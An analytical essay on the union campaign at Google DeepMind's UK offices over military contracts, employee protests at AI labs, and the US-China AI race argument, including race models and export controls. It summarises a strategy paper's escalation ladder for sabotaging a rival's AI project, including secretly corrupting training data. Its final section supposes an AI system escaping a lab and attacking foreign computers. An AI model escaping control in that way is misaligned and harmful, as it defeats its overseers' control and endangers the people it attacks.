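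Members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind then voted by 98% to seek recognition, meaning that Google would accept the union as the staff's representative in negotiations. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, dates the vote to April, while the union's own statement puts it in May. The staff wrote to Debbie Weinstein, Google's managing director for the UK and Ireland, and asked the company to recognise the CWU together with Unite, another large union. They had four demands, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*:

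- Google should stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI.
- It should restore the pledge it dropped in 2025.
- It should set up an independent body to oversee ethics.
- Each employee should have the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

The 98% is limited evidence of support among staff, because only CWU members could vote and the union has not said how many there were. Google was right to reply that the staff as a whole had not voted on a union. If Google recognised one, however, it would represent about 1,000 people and be what Nolan calls the world's first union at a frontier AI lab.

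Google rejected the request for union recognition on 19 May. A spokesperson said the company had declined to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday" but had offered to meet the unions through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). None of those three subjects was central to the unions' campaign. The offer gave the two sides 20 working days for talks, which they could extend, and delayed any attempt to compel recognition, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The Communication Workers Union welcomed the offer and said in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) that it expected a ballot of staff "in the coming months".

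The talks went badly. At the first meeting, an employee read out a letter complaining that the company had treated staff "as a problem handed off to HR". WIRED reported that DeepMind's HR representatives interrupted the reading twice. The letter also accused Google of closing or changing internal chat groups and preventing staff from replying to company messages about the union. The company said the appropriate people had attended, and later said it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of a union.

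Since the end of October 2026, a new law has given British unions the right to enter workplaces to recruit, and employers that keep refusing can be fined up to £500,000. On 2 November Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, speak to its UK staff in its offices. Prospect wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI at work, which are much easier subjects for Google to discuss than its contracts with the Pentagon.

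On 12 November, the CWU and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides recognition disputes. They asked it to confirm that they have enough support among staff to trigger a ballot. The proposed group is roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles, according to Bot Mutiny, though Steinhorn says 1,200.

The ballot had not taken place by 1 December, when Steinhorn described it as upcoming, and nobody had announced a date. DeepMind staff have therefore not yet voted to unionise, contrary to many headlines. The unions have polled their own members and asked for a vote of everyone else.

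The Central Arbitration Committee first decides whether to accept an application, and it accepts most of them, according to its *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026). The employer and the union then try to agree on the bargaining unit, the group of workers the union would represent. If they can't, the committee decides. For example, a CWU branch that also represents Wikimedia's British staff could not agree with their employer about including managers, and had to wait for a hearing on 29 October and a decision due three weeks later, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026).

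The Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) records that the CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and that the case ended more than a year later with a declaration that the union was not entitled to recognition. But reforms that took effect in April 2026 made recognition easier to win, as Clarkslegal's *Trade Union Law Changes from April 2026* explains. Unions used to need a majority of the votes and the support of at least 40% of the whole bargaining unit. Steinhorn says that more yes votes than no votes will now be enough. The organisers still hope that more than half the office will vote, since a narrow win on a low turnout would not frighten Google much.

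### What Google would have to negotiate

Even a large victory would not force Google to discuss the Pentagon. Parliament created the statutory procedure in 1999 for employers that would not deal with a union voluntarily. Under it, collective bargaining covers only pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to add other subjects. An employer that recognises a union voluntarily can discuss anything, including ethics, so voluntary talks could have covered all four demands. Google's refusal in May mattered because it left the workers with a procedure that need not cover any of those demands.

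DeepMind's managers already argue that staff may negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts they work on. They are probably right about what the law requires. The union would still gain a permanent organisation with legal protection for its representatives, and it could raise other subjects at every meeting. Google might agree to discuss them if refusing caused the company enough trouble.

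A strike is the obvious way for workers to put pressure on a lab, and the CWU has talked of "research strikes" in which staff would stop work on products such as the Gemini assistant. But British law protects a union from being sued over a strike only if the dispute is mainly about employment matters, such as working conditions or the allocation of work. In 1977 broadcasting staff planned to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute and blocked the action. Lord Denning suggested that the ruling might have been different if the union had asked for a term in its members' contracts that excused them from such work.

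Later judges doubted that a union could turn a political dispute into an employment dispute just by rewording its demand. Still, the DeepMind staff have a better legal case for striking over the right to refuse projects, which concerns their own duties, than over the demand that Google drop a customer. Neither demand is on the list of subjects for compulsory bargaining.

American law gives unions a longer list of subjects to bargain over. The National Labor Relations Act requires private employers to bargain in good faith over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". The company may discuss other subjects, but the union can't insist on them. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that a cleaning company didn't have to bargain over its decision to drop a nursing home as a customer, though it did have to bargain over the effects on the workers it dismissed as a result. A lab would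 very likely argue that it doesn't have to bargain over a decision to keep the Pentagon as a customer.

| Subject | UK, after statutory recognition | US, private employer with a recognised union |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, hours and holidays | Must negotiate | Must bargain |
| Using AI to monitor staff | Only if the employer agrees | Generally must bargain |
| Job losses that AI causes | Must consult on large redundancies under a separate law | Must bargain over the effects, and sometimes over the decision |
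| An individual right to refuse military projects | Only if the employer agrees | Arguable, because it concerns work assignments and discipline |
| Ending a military contract | Only if the employer agrees | No duty, except over the effects on staff |

In both countries the employer has to negotiate but can say no. The American list also helps only workers whose union has won recognition, and the law does not protect managers and supervisors, which could exclude some of the senior researchers with the most influence. Google's American staff formed the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021. Alphabet does not recognise it for bargaining, although the union has negotiated agreements for some of Google's contractors, according to WIRED's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Deals*.

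### Petitions, letters and resignations

Lab employees have had more practice with informal protest. The table compares the main attempts by what followed.

| Protest | What the employees wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018: about 4,000 signatures and several resignations | An end to a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage | Google gave up the contract and made its weapons pledge, which it removed in 2025 |
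| DeepMind letter, 2024: nearly 200 signatures | An end to military contracts | Google kept its military business |
| Turner's petition, February 2026: about 250 signatures | Limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance | Google signed without a binding prohibition on either |
| Google letter, April 2026: more than 600 signatures | No classified work; an ethics board that includes staff | Google signed the agreement |
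| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026: more than 1,100 signatures | US support for tools to pace automated AI development | Several lab leaders backed a slowdown; no law followed |
| Liguori's resignation, October 2026 | An end to military work; freedom to criticise | Google changed its contracts for new staff |

Maven is still the employees' greatest success. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal* reports that Google abandoned the project after the petition and resignations. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Google kept its promise for less than seven years. The promise was company policy, so executives could remove it without asking the people who had campaigned for it, whereas a union contract would have been harder to change.

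Current and former employees told Nolan that they had lost much of their bargaining power since 2018 because of layoffs, cost-cutting and the money going into AI. Steinhorn, by contrast, describes researchers whom DeepMind can't do without. The two accounts may both be true, since DeepMind is a small part of Google, which can replace most of its other employees more easily. Protest has also become riskier. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins at its American offices over Project Nimbus.

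Turner's experience does not fully test his own theory about star employees. He gathered his signatures within a day or two and addressed the petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, whose departure he thought would be a disaster for the company. Dean publicly signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Turner doesn't believe Dean used his position to stop Google's own agreement, and Dean stayed. So nobody knows what Google would have done if a few people of his rank had threatened to leave together.

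Unlike the other protests, *Pacing the Frontier* was addressed to the US government. Its signatories, who worked at several AI companies, asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. The letter may have made this easier for them. But it can't be the only reason, because Amodei had already called for much stricter regulation in June, and executives give up less when they agree to a slowdown that would also bind their competitors.

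Liguori's resignation produced the clearest recent result, though not the one she most wanted. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through the electricity grid. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped work the day after Google announced its Pentagon agreement, using sick leave and holiday. In October she sent colleagues a letter urging them to "stay human", and left. She told the BBC that her contract barred her from ever criticising Google and that she had decided to ignore the ban.

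Her colleagues found the same clause in their own contracts. Dozens discussed it internally, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. According to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), one of them told the Washington Post that the public often has no other way to learn of possible harms from AI. Another thought that even an unenforceable clause would "basically intimidate people".

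By early November Google had removed the lifelong restriction from the contracts it offers new staff. An executive told employees that the company doesn't apply it to people who have left, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) noted that existing contracts had not changed, and staff wanted more than the executive's assurance. By 1 December the company was considering amending those contracts too, Steinhorn reports, but the Pentagon agreement stayed in place.

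British law already voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a "protected disclosure", for instance about a crime or a danger to health and safety, though it sets stricter conditions for disclosures to the press. It probably doesn't protect an engineer who simply thinks a lawful military contract is immoral, so the clause mattered most for the kind of criticism Liguori made.

Similarly, OpenAI released former employees from non-disparagement terms in May 2024, after the news site Vox revealed them. In both cases publicity worked quickly, perhaps because the terms were embarrassing and the company lost little by dropping them. Ending a military contract, by contrast, would lose the company revenue and offend a government that also influences when models can be released.

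### Security as a reason to remove labour rights

Liguori says the labs "cannot afford" a strike because their models need continuous maintenance. An official responsible for a classified network that runs on Gemini might conclude from the same fact that Gemini's engineers should not be allowed to strike. Governments have cited national security to remove workers' rights before.

In January 1984, Margaret Thatcher's government banned staff at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, from belonging to national trade unions. The government cited industrial action that had disrupted the agency's work between 1979 and 1981, and offered each employee £1,000 in return for the lost rights. The unions offered a guarantee against disruption, but Thatcher rejected it.

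The unions took the government to court because it had not consulted them. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that staff would normally have had a right to be consulted. But ministers said consultation might have provoked the disruption they feared, and the judges accepted that national security came first. GCHQ eventually dismissed fourteen people who would not give up their union membership. A new Labour government lifted the ban in May 1997, thirteen years after it began.

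President Trump removed bargaining rights on a far larger scale on 27 March 2025, when he signed an order covering about a million workers at many federal agencies. A 1978 law lets the president exclude an agency from collective bargaining if its primary function is intelligence, investigation or national security work. The order applied this exclusion to most of the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, and to the Environmental Protection Agency. In explaining the order, the White House also complained that some federal unions had "declared war" on the president's agenda, which made the security justification look like a pretext.

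Judges in Washington and San Francisco blocked parts of the order in 2025, but appeals courts let the government enforce it while the cases continued. Several agencies cancelled their union contracts, and in August 2025 a second order added more agencies, including NASA. The House voted in December 2025 to restore the lost rights, with 20 Republicans joining the Democrats. To become law, the bill also needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

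Neither ban covered private companies, and workers can unionize even when their work is secret. About 3,200 machinists who build fighter jets for Boeing in the St. Louis area struck for more than three months in 2025. They were negotiating over pay and benefits, not over who would fly the planes. The DeepMind campaign would be harder for a government to tolerate because its members object to the military work itself.

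Staff would have much less protection if the government took over the labs, as Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted. A president could argue that a federal AI project was national security work and exclude its researchers from bargaining by order. Even in a private company, secrecy limits what a union can learn. British employers must normally give a recognised union the information it needs for bargaining, but not where disclosure would harm national security. (Whether representatives with security clearances could get round this is a question for later.)

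### Why unions disagree about AI

Unions representing workers outside the labs disagree about whether they want less AI or a share of the work it brings. Data centres need electricians, plumbers and other skilled builders, and the building trades are already benefiting from the boom, according to *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu and Martin, 2026). *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that some building trades unions have formed a partnership with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums on data centre construction. This puts them at odds with the residents who voted for limits in November.

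Other unions support a national moratorium on data centre construction. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause construction until federal safeguards are in place. Unions of nurses, professors and flight attendants backed it, according to Arria (2026), in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*. Arria also found union members who objected to their own leaders' embrace of AI.

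The Teamsters, who represent many drivers, are campaigning to require a human safety operator in autonomous trucks and taxis. Autonomous vehicle companies reply that driving kills and injures many people and that safer machines would save lives. A union that exists to protect drivers is badly placed to weigh jobs against safety for everyone else on the road, but the companies are no more neutral, because they would save the drivers' wages.

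These disagreements arise because each union answers to its own members. An electrician may get years of work from building data centres, while a translator may lose a career to the models that run in them. "There is no single voice for labor", Arthur Wheaton of Cornell University told Bomey. The AFL-CIO's member unions represent both building workers and nurses, and it has pressed state legislatures for restrictions that would not stop construction, such as limits on using AI to monitor workers or to make healthcare decisions without human oversight.

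Staff at different AI labs may also have different priorities. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States seemed more worried about AI threatening humanity's survival than about military contracts, though that worry might also lead them to organise. The same employee had heard that some Anthropic staff were interested in a union because they feared that the company's governance would centralise power. This is one anonymous person's impression of a competitor, but it suggests that a union at another lab might not make the same demands as the one in London. The electricians' unions could also campaign against engineers who wanted to slow AI down.

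## Whether rivalry with China requires control by a few

Lab employees who want to slow AI down and residents who want a say in its use are often told in Washington that China won't wait. People who say this can accept that workers and the public deserve a say and still argue that giving them one is too risky for the country. Leopold Aschenbrenner based much of his case for a government project on rivalry with China, and President Trump cites it when he opposes limits on development.

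The argument has five steps:

1. The country that first builds far more capable AI will gain a decisive advantage.
2. China is close behind the United States and will keep going whatever Americans do.
3. Consulting legislators, residents or staff takes time, which uses up the American lead.
4. Openness lets secrets reach China.
5. A small group should therefore decide.

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes that people usually argue about whether there is a race and say little about the other claims. But any of these claims could be false while the rest are true. The first two are also in some tension, because if Chinese labs keep matching American models within months, a lead of that length can't have been decisive so far.

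### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known mathematical account of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works safely. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

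A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own safety level alone.

Suppose there are two teams, with *µ* at 2 and *e* at 1. The American team has a capability of 1.4 and the Chinese team 1.0. If both teams know both capabilities, the Chinese team has nothing to lose by dropping all its precautions, which would give it a score of 1.0. To stay ahead, the American team must lower its safety level to 0.4, so it wins with a 60% chance of disaster.

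If each team knows only its own capability, then in equilibrium each sets its safety at half its capability. The American team then wins by 0.7 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 30%. If the teams don't know even their own capabilities, each expects to win half the time. Giving up one percentage point of safety would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point but also add half a point of disaster risk. Neither team gains by reducing safety, so both take every precaution.

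The table shows the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have, calculated from the same formulas with *µ* set to 2.

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can be harmful, and later work has qualified that finding. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but have more reason to cut corners when they learn they are close. An intelligence report on a Chinese lab could therefore make Washington calmer or more reckless, depending on how close it shows the race to be.

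The table gives some support to merging the American labs, since two teams are safer than five. But having fewer teams does not necessarily mean that fewer people have a say. One national project could answer to a whole legislature, while five companies could each answer to a single founder. A merger that alarmed Beijing might also increase enmity, which would undo some of the benefit.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they left out uncertain information, levels of enmity that vary between pairs of teams, and gradual development of the race. Their model also has no legislature, court or public that could require a team to take precautions, and the race ends when one team wins. The model is useful for showing why competitors cut corners, but its percentages are not forecasts.

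*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes one important assumption by letting a catastrophe be worse than losing to the rival. Two states each choose whether to race or to pause and make their AI safe. Winning by racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt about the technology. By the paper's formulas, both states race if the harm from a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. If the harm would be more than about 8.9 times that value, each state pauses whatever the other does. Between those figures, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same.

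So the choice between racing and pausing depends heavily on how bad people think a catastrophe would be. Intelligence agencies may know more about Chinese labs, but they have no special knowledge of how much risk a society should accept to win. That kind of question suits a citizens' assembly. Roussel and colleagues also admit that they treat each country as a single rational actor, although a governing party may care more about the next election than about the nation's long-term interest.

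### What a lead is worth

The best reason to think a small lead could become decisive is that AI might take over AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine copying an expert AI researcher 10,000 times and letting the copies design their successors. If this made progress ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A lab that started three months before its rival would, in those three months, make progress that would previously have taken about two and a half years.

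The tenfold figure is only an illustration. Writers in Lawfare object that a race has a finish line while military AI keeps developing, and that competitors quickly copy knowledge about AI. The experience of 2026 supports them, since competitors matched or passed one leading model after another. But no lab has yet fully automated its research, so past leads aren't conclusive evidence of what would happen once one does.

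Hendrycks and his co-authors take the possibility of a decisive lead seriously but oppose a crash programme to get one. If China believed the United States was about to gain permanent dominance or lose control of its AI, it would have good reason to sabotage the project, because waiting would be dangerous. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

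"Superintelligence Strategy" describes escalating attacks that a state could make on a rival's AI project. Spies would first find out what the project was doing. Insiders or hackers could then secretly corrupt the training data so that the model performed worse than expected. If that failed, the state could openly attack a data centre's cooling systems or power supply, and finally bomb it. A giant desert compound for a "Manhattan Project" would be visible from satellites. Building it underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. Many of the top researchers the project needed would also be Chinese nationals.

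This is a strong objection to a national project that openly aims at dominance, but it is less convincing as a description of stable deterrence. A training run that threatens another country's survival may look much like one for a commercial chatbot, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Sabotage can also fail to stop a determined state. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent, damaged Iranian centrifuges but only delayed the country's nuclear programme.

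Deterrence wouldn't give the public much control either. Intelligence agencies would judge which foreign projects were dangerous and prepare attacks on them. However, Hendrycks and colleagues also want rivals to let each other inspect data centres, so that neither has to rely on spies. Secrecy would make an American project look more threatening and therefore more likely to provoke an attack.

### How far behind China is

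*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models were behind the leading models. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

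Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives similar figures for September. It cites an average gap of about four months from the research group Epoch AI, and calculates a gap of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against comparing models from different periods on a single set of tests, because every test reflects what mattered when it was designed. But they judged in August that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, another Chinese model, could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue.

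These figures compare open models with closed ones, so they measure the gap between the two countries only indirectly. They also omit models that labs use internally but have not released, so the American lead could be longer than three months if American labs hold back more than Chinese ones do. Still, China is close enough in capability that the second step of the argument should be taken seriously.

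Chinese models are also spreading inside the United States. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record. The chairs wanted to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Mozilla reports that Washington had debated a ban earlier in the year and decided against it.

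Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, which limits what a small group in Washington can achieve. Officials can delay an American model, but an American company may already be running a Chinese one that is about three months behind.

### Using chips to buy time

The United States can also try to slow China down. Since 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent time on such chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap.

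The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Subsidiaries of American companies are exempt from the second requirement if the seller files reports. Commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show people, don't count towards the limit on remote access.

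Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure that US export rules use for chips. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than a company would use to train a frontier model. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't escape the rule by splitting its work among them. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

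Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work on the rule and wrote its text, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January, but this consultation is minimal because the rule took effect before officials heard any objections.

Even so, companies can read the threshold and the reasons for it, which they can't do with the government's framework for reviewing models before release. A measure aimed directly at China therefore didn't need to be secret. If the chip controls work, they also weaken the case for rushing at home, because a slower rival leaves Americans more time to consult each other. But the controls might also increase enmity and encourage China to develop its own chips, so it is hard to say how much time Americans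 will ultimately gain.

### What consultation would cost

The time needed for consultation depends on what people are deciding. An assembly that had already set general limits on military use wouldn't hold up a new model. A lab can also keep developing its next model while a release is on hold, though it loses sales and customer feedback during the delay.

Small groups of officials have caused delays too. In June and July, for example, they kept Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 from most customers. Those delays may have been justified, but they show that leaving a decision to a few officials doesn't always make it faster.

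The objection about time is much stronger against limits on the pace of development. If Chinese labs did not also wait, the 60-to-90-day waiting period Dario Amodei wants could use up between two-thirds and nearly all of the 93-day gap Raschka measured. Supporters of such a limit therefore need either a similar limit in China or a good argument that the added safety is worth losing most of the lead.

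### What openness gives away

Chinese efforts to obtain American AI technology are real. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while working with Chinese technology companies. The next month, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A developer can train its own model on another model's answers, a method known as distillation.

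Neither case involved giving the public a say. Ding had access because he worked at Google, and distillation requires only ordinary customer accounts. Hendrycks and colleagues think a spy could get into most AI companies by exploiting an unknown flaw in the messaging service Slack or the iPhone. Better security inside the labs would help against all of these threats. Reducing the number of people who decide on release or military use would help only if it also reduced the number who can access the weights or the research.

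Some things need to stay secret, including model weights, unpublished methods and the details of unfixed software flaws. Rules about who may buy a model, or what an army may do with it, are a different kind of information, and people can have a say in them without having a copy of the model.

Even if the first four steps were all true, they would show only that speed and secrecy matter, not whether the small group should consist of company managers, intelligence officials or elected legislators, or whether a court should be able to overrule it. A president who needs to act within hours can still be required to publish reasons within weeks. The case for a small group is strong in an emergency such as the theft of a model, but much weaker for lasting rules about surveillance or autonomous weapons.

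### Who decides in China

Some Americans argue that China's leaders can simply tell their labs what to do. The Cairo Review calls this partly true but mostly misleading. Beijing usually steers private companies instead of seizing them. It does this through public purchasing, access to computing power, cybersecurity reviews, party channels and informal instructions.

The state also decides which models the public can use. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register their models if they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which is also an office of the Communist Party, runs the system and publishes the names of registered services. The assessment covers political content as well as safety. The rules do not apply to models that a company uses only internally, so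 they control release much more tightly than research.

Companies still choose most of their products and compete fiercely. They also need talented engineers, open research networks and commercial customers, which a heavy-handed takeover could drive away. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, in contrast with American labs. The Chinese military is secretive, so this lack of evidence means less than it would in a more open country.

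The case of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, shows how the Chinese state can limit a company's freedom. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta announced it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks. Rong Zhihui (2026), in the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*, reports that the state planning agency's office for reviewing foreign investment banned the sale in April. Manus announced in August that it would remain independent.

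In October 2026 China proposed written limits on what its AI developers may send abroad. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the commerce and science ministries issued the draft, and 23 of the 40 technologies concern AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require permission for the other 26. The ban would cover the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

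According to Rong, exporting a large model's core technology would require permission if the model meets any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all pass the size test. But the controls exempt technology that is already public, so they would not affect the open versions of Kimi or Qwen. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it would not be exempt. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. The controls would mainly affect companies that sell or license the underlying technology, come under foreign ownership, or install an unpublished model abroad.

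Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the export control revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, saw it as a sign that the trade truce with Washington was fragile, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026). The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering at once.

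Public comments sometimes change Chinese rules. The first draft of the 2023 rules on generative AI would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. After companies and academics objected, the final version required only that companies take effective measures to improve the data's quality. But officials chose which comments to accept, and voters could not remove them for ignoring the rest. This process counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, as does the comment period on the American chip rule. Americans, however, can also sue the government, campaign freely and vote it out.

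Chinese workers have even less freedom to organize. The Communist Party leads the only legal union federation, the All-China Federation of Trade Unions. Employees cannot form an independent union, and the constitution has not included a right to strike since 1982. Workers still sometimes win better conditions. In 2019, technology workers began an online protest against working from 9 am to 9 pm six days a week, and two years later China's highest court declared such schedules illegal. In a case that Beijing officials published in 2025, arbitrators ruled that a company had unlawfully dismissed a worker whose job AI had taken over. Neither dispute gave workers any say over what a lab builds or who may use it.

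Private companies built China's leading models, and many of them published the weights, so China is a poor example of a country that caught up by letting a few officials run everything. A US government project that merged the labs to compete with China would be more centralised than the Chinese system.

### Whether race talk is a way to avoid regulation

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, thinks American companies have largely invented the race. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he argues that Beijing prioritizes long-term development, while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence. If he is right, the claim that China will race whatever Americans do is wrong, and American officials who act on that claim could start the race they fear.

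The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, describes how companies and their allies invoked an "arms race" with China to oppose a federal privacy law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and an AI accountability bill. More recently, they have used it to ask for public investment and other help. OpenAI argued that national security required a broad exception to copyright law for training AI. The Lawfare writers found similar language in the campaign to stop states from regulating AI, including a lobbyist's warning that different state laws would "only slow us down".

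Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, traces the same message through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. One example is an open letter to President Trump from Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Wang also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns against a crash programme. These positions can be consistent, because someone may want the United States to stay ahead without wanting it to seek total dominance.

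The critics have good evidence that companies use the rivalry selectively. A privacy law would have done little to help a Chinese lab overtake an American one. The AI Now Institute also notes that chipmakers such as Nvidia, which lose sales because of export controls, have been much less happy with policies that treat AI as a national security contest.

But an argument that serves a company's interests can still be true. The gap between American and Chinese public models is only a few months by most measures, and a jury has found that a Google engineer stole AI secrets to benefit China. Some Chinese executives also say they want superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, announced a plan to pursue it with more than $53 billion in investment. One company's plan is not a national programme, but it makes Ó hÉigeartaigh's distinction between Chinese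 and American goals less clear.

The rivalry can therefore be real without justifying everything people defend in its name. Someone who cites China to oppose a rule should be able to explain how the rule would help a Chinese lab, and by roughly how much. That is easy to do for a long pause by American labs alone, but much harder for a law that requires companies to publish their safety plans or a contract that bans domestic surveillance.

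### What the talks between Trump and Xi changed

If both countries accepted the same limits, Americans would have less reason to fear that their caution would help China. The Cairo Review reports that a dialogue on frontier AI was under consideration when Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, mainly because of Mythos. After Xi visited the United States in September, the two governments agreed to begin discussions on AI, according to China Money Network. Axios reported that they would also set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

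The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but did not say what these were. China said in its account that AI should remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks. In a narrower commitment that the White House put in writing, Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

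The channel could soon be useful if an AI system escaped from an American lab and attacked Chinese computers, because officials could explain that it was an accident before Beijing treated it as an act of war. But neither government has announced a limit on training, a common test for dangerous models or a way to check the other's data centres. Both tightened their export controls that autumn. The talks have made a misunderstanding less likely, but they have not yet given any lab a reason to slow down.

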